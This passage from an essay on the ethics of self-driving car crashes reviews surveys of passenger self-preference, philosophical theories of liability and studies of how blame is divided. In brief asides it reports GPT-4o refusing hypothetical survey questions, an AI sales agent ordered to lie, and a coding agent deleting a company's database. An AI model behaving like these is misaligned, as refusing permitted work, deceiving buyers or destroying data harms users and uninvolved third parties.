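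Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) ran seven studies in the United States and Denmark for *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. In the last one, 128 people in a Danish laboratory judged the same 28 crashes while imagining themselves as a pedestrian, an observer and a passenger. Those given up to a minute to decide chose to sacrifice the pedestrians 43% of the time as pedestrians, 50% as observers and 58% as passengers. Because the same people answered from all three positions, the differences can't come from comparing different groups of people. Participants given only five seconds spared the pedestrians more often from every position, so time pressure did not simply make people favor themselves.

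How strongly people favor themselves also depends on how bad the alternative is. For *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (2019), Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues showed 184 people crashes in virtual reality. In one, a car with two occupants could hit either two pedestrians or a parked van. Nearly everyone, including people in the passenger's seat, preferred that it hit the van. When the alternative was going over a cliff, only about half preferred to endanger the occupants, and passengers were significantly less willing to do so than pedestrians or observers. People seem much more willing to risk injury for a stranger than to accept near-certain death.

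In a second study, Kallioinen and colleagues showed 368 people simple animations of a car that could hit between one and four pedestrians or swerve into a freight train. People in different roles largely agreed about what a self-driving car should do, but they disagreed about human drivers. Those in the pedestrian role favoured a human driver swerving to spare even one pedestrian, whereas observers favoured it only when four were in danger. Self-preference is common, but it doesn't appear in every experiment, and it often shifts the balance of answers without reversing it.

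### One passenger against one pedestrian

Results conflict for the running case of one rider and one pedestrian. In one of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, only 23% of people approved of sacrificing a passenger to save a single pedestrian. In Frank and colleagues' first study, about two thirds of people in the passenger role and more than three quarters in the pedestrian role chose to sacrifice the passenger. Most of Mayer and colleagues' observers also spared a lone pedestrian, but Kallioinen and colleagues' participants tended to let a self-driving car protect its occupant when the numbers were equal.

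The pictures may explain some of this. Frank and colleagues drew their pedestrian on a crosswalk, where a car should give way. In their Danish experiment, the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian were 3.6 times as high when the pedestrian was crossing against a red light. People seem to care about who has a right to be where they are, as well as how many will die. That favours the pedestrian in the running case, who was on the pavement.

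None of these four groups tested a crash quite like the taxi's, in which the pedestrian suffers a smaller injury than the rider would have. Some people who would let a passenger die to spare a pedestrian's life might still accept the pedestrian's broken leg if it saved the passenger from a worse injury. So we can't tell from the surveys whether most people would approve of the swerve.

### Front seat and back seat

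In their fifth study, Frank and colleagues asked 302 people in the United States about a crash involving one passenger and one pedestrian. Half of the pictures showed the passenger in the left front seat, where an American driver would sit, but with no steering wheel. The other half showed the passenger in the middle of the back seat. The car drove itself, as participants knew, so the passenger had equally little control in either seat.

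| Participant's role | Sacrificed the pedestrian, passenger in front | Sacrificed the pedestrian, passenger in back | Odds ratio, from these percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 15.7% | 30.0% | 2.3 |
| Passenger | 18.4% | 44.9% | 3.6 |
| Observer | 25.5% | 28.8% | 1.2 |

The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't. With about 49 people in each passenger group, the percentages correspond to 9 people who made the choice and 40 who didn't in the front-seat group, and 22 who did and 27 who didn't in the back-seat group. The odds are 0.23 in the front-seat group and 0.81 in the back-seat group, which is 3.6 times as high.

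Frank and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.23 (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 4.03) for all three roles combined, after adjusting for age, sex and other factors. They describe this as a 2.23 times higher likelihood, which overstates the increase a little. With the roles combined, the share of people who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from about 20% to about 34%, a factor of 1.7.

Frank and colleagues explain this by saying that a person in the "driver's" seat appears to have *agency*, or control over what happens. Participants may therefore have thought the front-seat passenger more responsible for the car and less entitled to protection. But the seat should then have affected observers' answers too, and these barely changed. Frank and colleagues report no test of whether the effect differed between roles, and with about fifty people in each group, the differences between rows could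 be chance. They also did not vary the seat in their later laboratory experiment. There are other possible explanations, for instance that a figure in the back looks more like a customer, or more helpless.

Another experiment, reported in Gill's *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020), suggests something similar. According to Novak's *A Generalized Framework for Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), participants were more willing to harm a pedestrian when they imagined riding in a self-driving car than when they imagined driving a regular one. Novak links this to how people attribute responsibility. If both findings hold up, people who feel less in charge of a car also feel freer to let it protect them.

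People would be mistaken if they inferred an extra duty to bear the car's risks from the seat alone. A rider who moved to the front of the taxi would gain no control over it, and so no extra duty. The supervising driver has extra duties because he or she has a brake pedal and has agreed to watch the road.

### Other countries and recent surveys

Preferences differ between countries. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan to choose between cars that would save the most people, their occupants or pedestrians. Most British respondents wanted a car that would save the most people or protect their own family. Japanese respondents preferred to save pedestrians, even as buyers. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a driverless car with a compulsory setting than one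 that let them choose. The paper also describes a survey of 580 people in China who would pay more for a car that protected its occupants, so preferences differ within East Asia too.

The preference for sparing pedestrians still appears in recent work. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine* (2025), a study of brain responses, the 34 participants chose more often to sacrifice a car's passengers than to sacrifice pedestrians.

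The gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy looks less certain. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between cars that differed in five ways, including price, the yearly chance of an accident and who would be responsible for one. Whether the car protected its driver or a pedestrian had no significant effect on how attractive people found it. A lower chance of an accident made a car much more attractive, as did making the manufacturer or software developer responsible instead of the driver.

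An average effect near zero can occur when people have opposite preferences, and Kim and colleagues found that men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect drivers. Still, their method is closer to how people buy cars than that of Bonnefon and colleagues, who asked people to picture a car killing them and a relative, and then asked whether they would buy it. Few people think about this when they buy a car, and the risk of it happening is tiny compared with the overall risk of a crash.

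### Language models in the passenger's place

People may soon let AI agents choose cars for them, or ask a model which car to buy. For *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues gave two of Bonnefon's surveys to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and to two versions of it they had trained further on 400 examples of a simple economic game. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The researchers ran each survey 200 times per model, telling the model to imagine being a passenger.

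All three models always answered that the car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. When asked to imagine riding with a family member, the original GPT-4o rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 66 out of 100, and a car that protects its passengers at 14. The human participants had leaned toward the protective car. The self-interested version was only 20% willing to buy the life-saving car with a family member on board, compared with 87.5% with a coworker, but it was unwilling to buy the protective car too.

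These answers reveal little about how a passenger would feel, because a language model has no body in the car. The original model also often refused to answer until the researchers told it the scenarios were hypothetical, and Lu and colleagues suspect that its safety training pushed it towards harmless-sounding choices. The results matter more for delegation, because a model that answers this way might recommend a car its user would not have chosen. The user's own preferences would then explain little about why they ended up with it.

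### From imagined crashes to real ones

Nearly all of these studies offer two options and make it clear who will be harmed. A real car has to compare risks, and can often brake hard without it being certain that this will prevent a collision. The two-option format can also force people to express a preference they don't have. Takaguchi and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat the two groups equally, about 40% did so.

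What people say about a crash may differ from what they would do in one. Kallioinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to protect pedestrians than people steering a car in a simulator were. This may mean that surveys underestimate how much people favor themselves, or that people panic at the wheel, in which case their calmer answer is a better guide to their values. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, argues that virtual reality can make such research more realistic, but participants still know that nobody will die.

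How researchers pose the question also matters. In *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), Zackova and Romportl asked some of their 430 Czech respondents to imagine sitting in the car and others to imagine voting on a rule for all cars. They conclude that the voting version is less biased and recommend it for public debates. This is good advice for choosing a law, but researchers studying riders need to know what people want when they themselves are in danger.

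### Whether self-preference is excusable

Even if most passengers want their car to put them first, that doesn't make it permissible. One expert interviewed for *All things equal* (2025) reasoned that self-driving cars should behave as human drivers do, and that human drivers are egoistic by nature. But people usually excuse a driver who swerves into someone to save themselves because the driver was terrified and had only a second to react. The engineers who decide how a car will behave have months to think and are not in danger.

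Appeals to people's preference for their own safety also cancel out. Mayer and colleagues found this preference in both pedestrians and passengers, so if the passenger's wish to be safe justified the swerve, the pedestrian's would equally justify forbidding it.

A better defence is that each person's life matters specially to them, and that few people think anyone must be a hero. This excuses a rider for hoping to survive, and even for feeling relieved afterwards that the taxi swerved. But refusing to make a sacrifice is different from imposing one on somebody else, because doing harm is usually much harder to justify than allowing it. How much danger a car may shift onto people outside it, if any, depends on what its users owe those people. Surveys cannot establish this, and Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that empirical research alone cannot determine how cars should behave.

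The surveys weaken the excuse that accepting a risk for other people is too much to ask. Most people in the passenger role said the car should sacrifice them to save several others, and nearly all preferred hitting a van to hitting pedestrians. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles*, report that people who imagine an equal chance of being the passenger or the pedestrian value cars that minimise deaths above cars that protect passengers. They compare this to choosing rules behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which position one will occupy. Most riders are pedestrians on other days, so they have reason to consider both positions before deciding what they want from a car.

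### Whether wanting protection makes a rider responsible

Suppose two riders take the same taxi on different days, and both times it swerves in the same way to avoid a truck. One rider had hoped the taxi would put passengers first, while the other would rather have been hit by the truck. The first rider's hope may reflect on their character, but it didn't influence the car. Neither rider contributed to the choice, so neither is responsible for it. Survey results about passengers in general can't change this, because responsibility for a harm depends on what a person did and knew.

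An owner who chooses how their car behaves is in a different position. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one of several moral algorithms is to blame for the harm it causes, and leave the question open. If the owner picks "save the occupants" over "save the most" and the car later hits three people to protect the owner, that choice helped decide who was hurt. The owner is at least answerable for the choice, and partly to blame for the harm if the choice was unjustified. They still did less wrong than a seller who orders an AI agent to lie to gain $1,500, because staying alive is a much better reason to endanger others than making money is to deceive them.

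Many buyers will be somewhere between this owner and the rider. They might choose a model partly for its reputation for protecting passengers, without ever seeing a setting. Such a buyer is slightly complicit if they know the car unfairly endangers pedestrians, just like a rider who knowingly books such a taxi. A manufacturer could not use these customers as an excuse, because it decides what to build. The Korean results also suggest that it could sell cars by making them safer overall and accepting responsibility for accidents.

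Takaguchi and colleagues favour letting owners choose a setting, because this seems likely to persuade the most people to switch to safer cars. Some owners might prefer to leave that decision, and the responsibility for it, to the manufacturer or the law.

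## Whether the occupant should bear the risk

The surveys could not settle how much danger a car may shift from its user to other people, because that depends on what the user owes them. A user might owe them something without having done anything wrong. Suppose a car must hit either the person who set it moving or a stranger lying in a park. Many people would say it should hit the person who set it moving, even if that person took every care. Philosophers who agree would say that this person is *liable* to the harm, meaning that by setting the car moving, they lost their right not to bear it.

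### The conscientious driver

McMahan imagines a driver who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. Freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows it up with the driver inside. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed because he chose to put a heavy machine in motion for his own purposes, knowing there was a tiny chance he would lose control of it.

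The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, as McMahan admits. He relies instead on driving being a kind of activity that people know endangers others. He contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly connected to a bomb. If the man presses "send", he will kill somebody, but phone calls do not normally endanger anyone, so he is neither responsible for the threat nor liable to be harmed.

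McMahan describes the moral difference between the driver and the pedestrian as comparatively slight. It decides who should die only because the harm cannot be divided. If the pedestrian could save herself by injuring the driver without killing him, but would suffer a minor injury herself, she might have to accept that injury. Fault increases liability, so the supervising driver who looked away is more liable than the conscientious driver. If the car could have spared the cyclist by running into a ditch, the driver would have had little reason to complain about breaking a collarbone there.

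The rider contributes less directly to the danger, since they only summoned the taxi. But on McMahan's view, a person can be liable for a threat without being its immediate cause. An official whose legal arguments make torture possible can be liable for the torture, but a murderer's mother is not liable for the murder just because she had the child. McMahan does not say exactly which causal connections count. The rider seems more like the official than the mother, because the taxi makes the trip at the rider's request.

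### Thomson and Quong on blameless threats

In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) argues that you may defend yourself against someone who threatens your life, even if they are not responsible at all for the threat. In one example, a truck driver tries to run you down because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may blow up the truck. Although the driver is not at fault, he is about to violate your right not to be killed, and she thinks this is enough to mean that he has no right that you not kill him. She says the same about a man who will crush you when he lands after a villain pushes him off a cliff. McMahan thinks this goes too far, because a falling man can't violate a right any more than a falling boulder can.

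On Thomson's account, you may not save yourself from a runaway trolley by turning it onto a bystander, or by blowing it up if the explosion would kill someone standing beside the track. It is hard to say whether a taxi passenger counts as a bystander, since the taxi would kill the pedestrian and the passenger is merely inside it. If being inside doesn't make the passenger a killer, Thomson's account may protect passengers better than McMahan's does.

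Thomson's rule about bystanders also counts against the taxi's swerve in the running case. The danger came from the truck, and the taxi turned it onto someone who had no part in it. But she states the rule for cases of one life against another, so it does not settle whether a car may break one person's leg to spare another a worse injury.

Jonathan Quong denies that the conscientious driver is liable. On his view, people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have. For example, a frightened householder attacks a harmless stranger, mistaking him for the stranger's twin, an escaped murderer. The attack would be justified only if the stranger had lost his right not to be attacked. A careful driver doesn't treat anyone as lacking a right. Quong thinks careful driving is permissible because it carries very little risk and benefits nearly everyone, including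 people who don't drive but receive deliveries or take buses.

Quong still allows the pedestrian to save herself. In an interview for the Carnegie Council, he discusses a case where someone is falling from a cliff towards a person below. He calls this tragic because both are innocent, and says the person below has a personal permission to infringe the other's rights. That permission does not extend to grabbing a bystander as a shield.

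One can accept Quong's defence of driving and still think that drivers should bear the losses when it goes wrong. Most people would expect a driver whose steering failed to pay for the dent in her neighbour's car, even though she was entitled to be on the road. Permission to take a risk does not obviously include permission to make someone else pay for the damage. But it is a large step from making a driver pay for a dent to making her lose her life, and Quong's view is attractive because it avoids that step.

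This disagreement matters a great deal for self-driving cars. Quong's permission belongs only to people who are themselves in danger, which a programmer in an office is not. If the user isn't liable either, the programmer has no reason of this kind to put the pedestrian or the user first.

### Kauppinen's argument

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen extends liability to people who pose no threat themselves but create a situation in which somebody is likely to get hurt. Three men race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, but she can swerve onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, even to save three people at the risk of one. In a second version, the three are marathon runners who followed misleading signs and reasonably believe the road is closed. They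 are not liable, so the driver should swerve.

Kauppinen gives three conditions for being at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation. The person must have been in a position to know that their action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation. They must have had an alternative that would not have placed an unreasonable burden on themselves or others. They must also have acted voluntarily. The men from the party meet all three conditions, while the marathon runners fail the first.

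He then imagines Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car well maintained. It goes out of control through no fault of his, and can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen argues as follows:

1. Someone who chooses to use a self-driving car, and has reasonable alternatives, is at least minimally responsible if it puts others in serious danger, because they should know that this can happen.
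2. Anyone who is minimally responsible for such a danger is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So even a careful user is slightly liable.
4. A person sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. A third party who can direct an unavoidable danger at either a liable or a non-liable person must direct it at the liable one, unless something else overrides this, such as a catastrophe or a special obligation.
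6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party.
7. So the programmer must make the car direct the danger, or the larger share of it, at its user by default.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would reject the first step. They hold that a user whose car crashes did nothing that other users don't do, and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may remove blame without removing liability. He bases the user's liability on fairness. Jerry gambled and lost, and it seems unfair for Janey, who did not gamble, to bear the consequences of his choice.

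In the sixth and most original step, Kauppinen compares Jerry with Sherry, a careful driver whose ordinary car is heading for a sunbather. She can save him only by steering into a ravine, and she might be permitted not to, because morality may not require people to give up their lives. A programmer cannot use this excuse, because the programmer's own life is not at stake. The rule requires Jerry only to accept, when he gets in, a minute chance that his car will sacrifice him, not to choose the ravine in a moment of terror. This seems a fair reply to the objection that the rule is too demanding.

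Since Jerry is only slightly liable, Kauppinen would prefer him to share the burden with Janey. A car cannot split a death between two people, so Kauppinen suggests that it might choose at random, with a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. No human driver could do this in an emergency.

### Four harder cases

A disabled rider who cannot drive, and has no bus or taxi with a human driver to take, may not meet Kauppinen's second condition. If the only alternative is never leaving home, that alternative is unreasonably burdensome and the rider is not liable. But the same rider might have had a reasonable alternative to a particular trip, such as having groceries delivered. McMahan faced a similar difficulty. He felt that an ambulance driver's purpose should matter, but found no principled line between driving an ambulance, taking a sick dog to the vet and going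 to a philosophy conference. A driverless taxi could not draw this line either without asking passengers why they were travelling and how else they could have gone.

A child passenger is a clearer exception. A six-year-old whose parents put her in a self-driving car could not understand the risk and did not choose it in the way that liability requires. Her parents may be liable, but crashing the car into a ravine would harm her along with them. Kauppinen simplifies his argument by assuming a single user. If children may be on board, a rule that always favours people outside the car would sometimes shift danger from one innocent person to another.

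Suppose that a robotaxi is much less likely than a human driver to injure anyone, and that the rider would otherwise have driven. By choosing the taxi, they made pedestrians safer. Kauppinen's conditions, read literally, still make the rider responsible, because they could have stayed at home. But if the fair comparison is with the trip they would otherwise have made, they did not add to anyone's risk, and it seems perverse to program the taxi as though they had endangered the pedestrian. Kauppinen could answer that someone who fires a gun carefully is still responsible for where the bullet goes, even if they used to fire it carelessly. This answer is reasonable if the trip was for pleasure, but weaker if the rider had to travel and chose the safest available way.

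The safer taxis become, the harder it is to defend the first premise. If they were safe enough, taking one would be like making a phone call, which could kill someone, though the caller has no reason to expect it. Susanne Burri argues that using foreseeability to draw a principled line between the conscientious driver and other blameless people who cause harm leads to a dilemma. McMahan acknowledges the problem of how likely a harm must be to count as foreseeable but sets it aside. Kauppinen says that the answer depends on both the probability and the size of the harm, which is sensible but leaves the threshold unspecified.

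Reckless pedestrians create a problem for the fourth premise. Someone who runs into the road for a dare is more responsible for the danger than a rider who booked a taxi, so the taxi should not swerve into a ravine to save them. But the lost marathon runners would look much the same as this person to a camera. Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at telling carelessness from an honest mistake, and that near-future cars would not be. He therefore suggests that human drivers might have to take over in places crowded with pedestrians, though he recognises this would probably mean more accidents.

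Better perception would help only partly, because what makes someone reckless may have happened out of sight. A man sprinting across the road might be racing his friends or fleeing an attacker. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports the philosopher John Harris's objection that machines should not be in a position to "punish" people by condemning them to death. Harris's worry becomes more serious if the car judges on slight evidence, although liability is not punishment. Unless recklessness is obvious, it would be safer for the car to ignore it and brake as hard as it can.

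Companies may also use the idea of recklessness to excuse unsafe cars. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) criticises the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng for advising pedestrians to be "lawful" and "considerate" around self-driving cars. Pedestrians have duties, but developers should not make them mainly responsible for avoiding a machine that someone else put on the road.

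### Rival rules for the same car

The simplest alternative is to program cars to minimise total harm, whoever suffers it. Hübner and White (2018) explain in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend this rule by appealing to self-interest. Gogoll and Müller start from much the same social dilemma as Bonnefon and colleagues, in which a protective car is better for each person but worse for everyone if all choose one, so they want one compulsory rule. Because nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future accident, Gogoll and Müller assume that a person is equally likely to occupy any of them. With N positions, each person's expected harm is the total harm divided by N, so the rule that minimises the total is best for everyone.

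The assumption of equal chances is doubtful. A child who walks to school every day is much more likely to be the pedestrian than the passenger, and some people never ride in cars at all. Hübner and White object more fundamentally that the same reasoning would support a "survival lottery", another of Harris's ideas, in which doctors kill randomly chosen healthy people and use each one's organs to save several patients. The lottery would reduce everyone's chance of dying early, but most people find it abhorrent.

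Hübner and White would minimise harm among people "involved" in a crash and give special protection to those who are "uninvolved". They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" without choosing between them. Under the first, anyone who would be unharmed if the car did nothing is uninvolved. Under the second, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they were, did not choose to enter traffic and do not benefit from self-driving cars. The pedestrian on the pavement is uninvolved under both, at least if they do not use such cars. Janey is uninvolved only under the second, because the car will hit her unless it turns away. A pedestrian on a crosswalk with a car heading straight for her is probably involved under both, so they would have the car minimise harm between her and its passengers. Kauppinen would protect her more, provided she was crossing carefully.

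Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) adopted a similar limit in its ninth rule, which says that people "involved in the generation of mobility risks" must not sacrifice "non-involved parties". This does not protect everybody outside the vehicle, since other drivers also help to create traffic risks. The same rule forbids programming cars to select victims by age, sex or other personal features, or to offset one victim against another. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The eighth rule says that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Commission thus forbids sacrificing non-involved parties but does not say that users must sacrifice themselves, which is a more modest position than Kauppinen's.

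Others think a car should put its passengers first. Borenstein and colleagues quote Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, who said to "save the one in the car" if that is the only death you know you can prevent. Part of his reasoning is that a car has more information about its passengers than about people outside. Borenstein and colleagues reply that this could encourage manufacturers to keep improving safety features for passengers, who are their likely customers, while ignoring or playing down the safety of everyone else.

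A better argument for protecting passengers is that a taxi company has accepted the rider's fare and taken charge of their safety. This would challenge Kauppinen's sixth premise, since a company with special obligations to the rider isn't a neutral third party. Such obligations are real, but they usually entitle people to extra help rather than to have others harmed for them. For example, a bodyguard may step in front of a client but may not push a passer-by there. Likewise, the company's promise to the rider cannot remove the pedestrian's rights, because the pedestrian never gave them up.

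| Rule | The taxi, which can brake or swerve onto the pavement | Jerry's car, which will hit Janey unless it enters the ravine |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Swerve, because a broken leg is the lesser injury | No preference, because the dangers are equal |
| Hübner and White | Brake | Ravine on the second reading of "uninvolved", no preference on the first |
| Ethics Commission | Brake | Unclear, because the rule does not say whether failing to turn away is a sacrifice |
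| Passengers first | Swerve | Hit Janey |
| Kauppinen | Brake, if the rider is partly responsible for the danger | Ravine, or a lottery weighted against Jerry |

Kauppinen's verdict on the taxi is conditional because the truck driver, not the rider, created most of the danger. If the rider were not responsible, the rider and pedestrian would be equally innocent, and Kauppinen's approach would default to minimising harm, which favours the swerve. The rider chose to enter traffic, where trucks sometimes cross the line, but that is a weak basis for liability. The case against the swerve is therefore stronger if it rests on the wrongness of redirecting a danger onto someone who was safe.

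### Discounting harm to the user

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on liability. Suppose injuries are scored from 0 for no harm to 100 for death. If the taxi brakes, the rider has a 50% chance of an injury scoring 40, an expected harm of 20. If it swerves, the pedestrian has a 75% chance of a broken leg scoring 20, an expected harm of 15, so a car that minimises total harm will swerve.

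Now suppose that the car discounts harm to the rider by a fraction *d* because the rider is liable. It should brake when

(1 − *d*) × 20 < 15

which is true when *d* is more than 0.25. At exactly 25% the options are equal, and above that the taxi should protect the pedestrian. The threshold changes with the people and injuries involved.

| People at risk | Expected harm from braking | Expected harm from swerving | Discount above which the taxi should brake |
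|---|---|---|---|
| One adult rider, one pedestrian | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| The same, but the pedestrian risks only bruises | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| The same, but the dangers are equal | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Four adult riders, one pedestrian | 80 | 15 | About 81% |
| One adult and one child in the taxi, one pedestrian | 40 | 15 | None is enough |

In the last row, the child is not liable, so the car can't discount her share of the harm. Her expected harm of 20 alone is more than the pedestrian's 15.

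Nobody has a way to measure the right discount. For a careful rider it should be small, since McMahan and Kauppinen both think such a rider is only slightly liable. A discount of 25% is arguable, but one of 90% would treat the rider's safety as almost worthless. Discounts have a weakness in the third row, where even a discount of 1% would send the whole danger to the rider every time. Kauppinen's lottery avoids this. With his odds, the rider's expected harm would be 16 and the pedestrian's 4.

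The calculation so far counts an injury the same whether the car swerves and causes it or brakes and fails to prevent it. If harm to someone who would otherwise have been safe counts one and a half times as much, the pedestrian's 15 becomes 22.5, and the taxi should brake even if the rider is not liable at all. In the second row, the same weighting raises the pedestrian's 2 only to 3, so the taxi may swerve unless the discount is more than 85%. Few people would object to bruising a pedestrian to save a rider from a serious injury.

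### When software moves a financial loss

Liability can cover financial losses as well as injuries. *Defensive and Remedial Liability* defines it as having less than the usual moral protection against bearing a cost. The user of an AI agent might therefore be liable to bear a loss that the agent's actions would otherwise impose on a stranger.

The lie about the crash is a poor example, because Kauppinen's argument is about accidents in which somebody must be hurt. The agent could have told the truth. The car was worth $1,500 less than the buyer paid, and that loss was the seller's from the start.

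A better example would be a fault in an online marketplace that leads the agent to accept two buyers for the same car. Each buyer has already paid a haulier a non-refundable $300. One of them will get no car, so somebody has to lose $300, and the agent can either leave the loss with her or pay her from the seller's account. If the seller knew that agents sometimes make mistaken commitments, could easily have sold the car without one, and freely chose to use one, then all three of Kauppinen's conditions hold and the agent should pay that buyer.

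In some ways the argument is stronger here than for cars. Only $300 is at stake, so the seller cannot object that morality never requires people to give up their lives. Money can also be divided, so nobody has to draw lots. If the buyer was a little hasty in booking the haulier, she could bear $60 of the loss and the seller $240. The argument is again weakest on foresight, because a first-time user who had no reason to expect double bookings is more like the man with the wired phone than the conscientious driver.

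Most of the risks that agents shift in bargaining are different, because the other side can agree to them. Suppose the car has a 20% chance of needing a $2,000 gearbox, which is an expected cost of $400. If the agent discloses this and the buyer accepts the car for $400 less, she has consented to the risk and has no complaint if the gearbox fails. If the agent hides the risk, the seller has wronged her through the agent, and we can explain why without a theory of accidents. A rival seller who loses the sale to a lower price has no claim either, because no seller has a right to the buyer's business.

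People outside the bargain have a stronger claim not to bear the risk. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, some of those affected had only rented cars from firms that used the company's software. They had not chosen the agent, and most had probably never heard of PocketOS. They resemble Hübner and White's uninvolved people on the second reading, and it would be unfair to make them bear the harm from a convenience that someone else chose.

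When the loss is financial, however, someone other than the user can bear it instead of the stranger. A taxi company may be much more responsible than its rider for how its cars behave, but it cannot take the rider's place in a crash. The developer of a sales agent or the operator of a faulty marketplace, by contrast, can pay the $300. If one of them was better able than the seller to foresee and prevent the double booking, Kauppinen's reasoning implies that they should pay before the seller does.

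## How observers divide blame between user, AI and developer

Observers may blame a user who did nothing wrong or excuse one who did. *Assigned blame* is the blame people place on someone, while *deserved blame* depends on what that person did, knew and could control. Psychologists can measure assigned blame by asking people to rate the characters in a story. These ratings don't measure deserved blame, though they are sometimes relevant to it.

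### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, told 786 Americans about a car whose brakes fail as it approaches a pedestrian on a mountain road. In one version, the car is driving itself and Hank, who is inside, can override it. The car stays in its lane although the other lane is empty, Hank decides not to override it, and the pedestrian dies. Other versions swapped the roles, or gave both to humans or both to machines. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they were similar.

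| Main driver | Driver who could override | Rating of main driver | Rating of driver who could override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When a human driver and a machine driver both failed, people blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. The human's blame rating hardly depended on who the other driver was, but the machine's was 11 to 15 points lower when the other driver was human. The gap therefore came from people blaming the machine less when it was paired with a human, rather than blaming the human more for being paired with a machine.

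This leniency disappeared when only one driver made a mistake, by swerving out of a clear lane into a pedestrian. Participants rated that driver between 81 and 87, whether human or machine. The leniency also disappeared in another study of 973 people, in which the car had to hit either one person or five.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when a driver has also failed. They see the same pattern in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence for it. One crash is weak evidence for their concern. Hank is also a poor stand-in for the supervising driver who looked away from the road, because Hank could have saved a man's life and decided not to. A rating of 73 seems reasonable for that decision.

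### A machine driving alone

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found what looks like the opposite in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read several stories in which either a human driver or an automated car made a mistake and crashed. They blamed the automated car slightly more, but the difficulty of the situation affected blame much more. In the larger study, average blame across both kinds of driver was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

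These participants judged one driver at a time, so no human shared the machine's failure. Awad and colleagues also tested lone drivers, in a study of 779 people. When the driver failed to swerve, participants assigned almost the same blame, about 76, to a human in an ordinary car and to a fully autonomous car or its maker. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. A machine on its own gets about as much blame as a human or slightly more, and it gets less when a human fails alongside it.

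It is unclear why a machine acting alone should get more blame than a human. Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought the automated car more likely to make a mistake, so disappointed high expectations don't explain the result. Participants may have held the car to a higher standard. *Humans, machines, and double standards* reports a similar bias in crash dilemmas, where people judged human drivers' actions more permissible, and suggests that people may find it easier to imagine themselves in a human driver's place. But *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites an experiment in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident.

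Awad and colleagues asked about a passenger in the car, which Franklin and colleagues did not. In their fully autonomous car, Hank is the only passenger and cannot override it. When the car swerved into a pedestrian, Hank's blame rating was 30, compared with 81 for the car or its maker. When it failed to avoid a pedestrian, the ratings were 33 and 76. The researchers suggest that people may see passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting in.

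A simpler explanation is that people rarely give anyone a zero. In the same study, a human who drove correctly until the machine wrongly took over got 24, and the maker of an ordinary car got 18 when its driver swerved into someone. Hank's 30 is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence that people think a rider has done something wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

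Hank's case does not test this idea well, because he had an override and decided not to use it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested it much better in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They told 250 people about a car that drove itself well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver had been watching the road throughout, looking for a podcast, reading news articles, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

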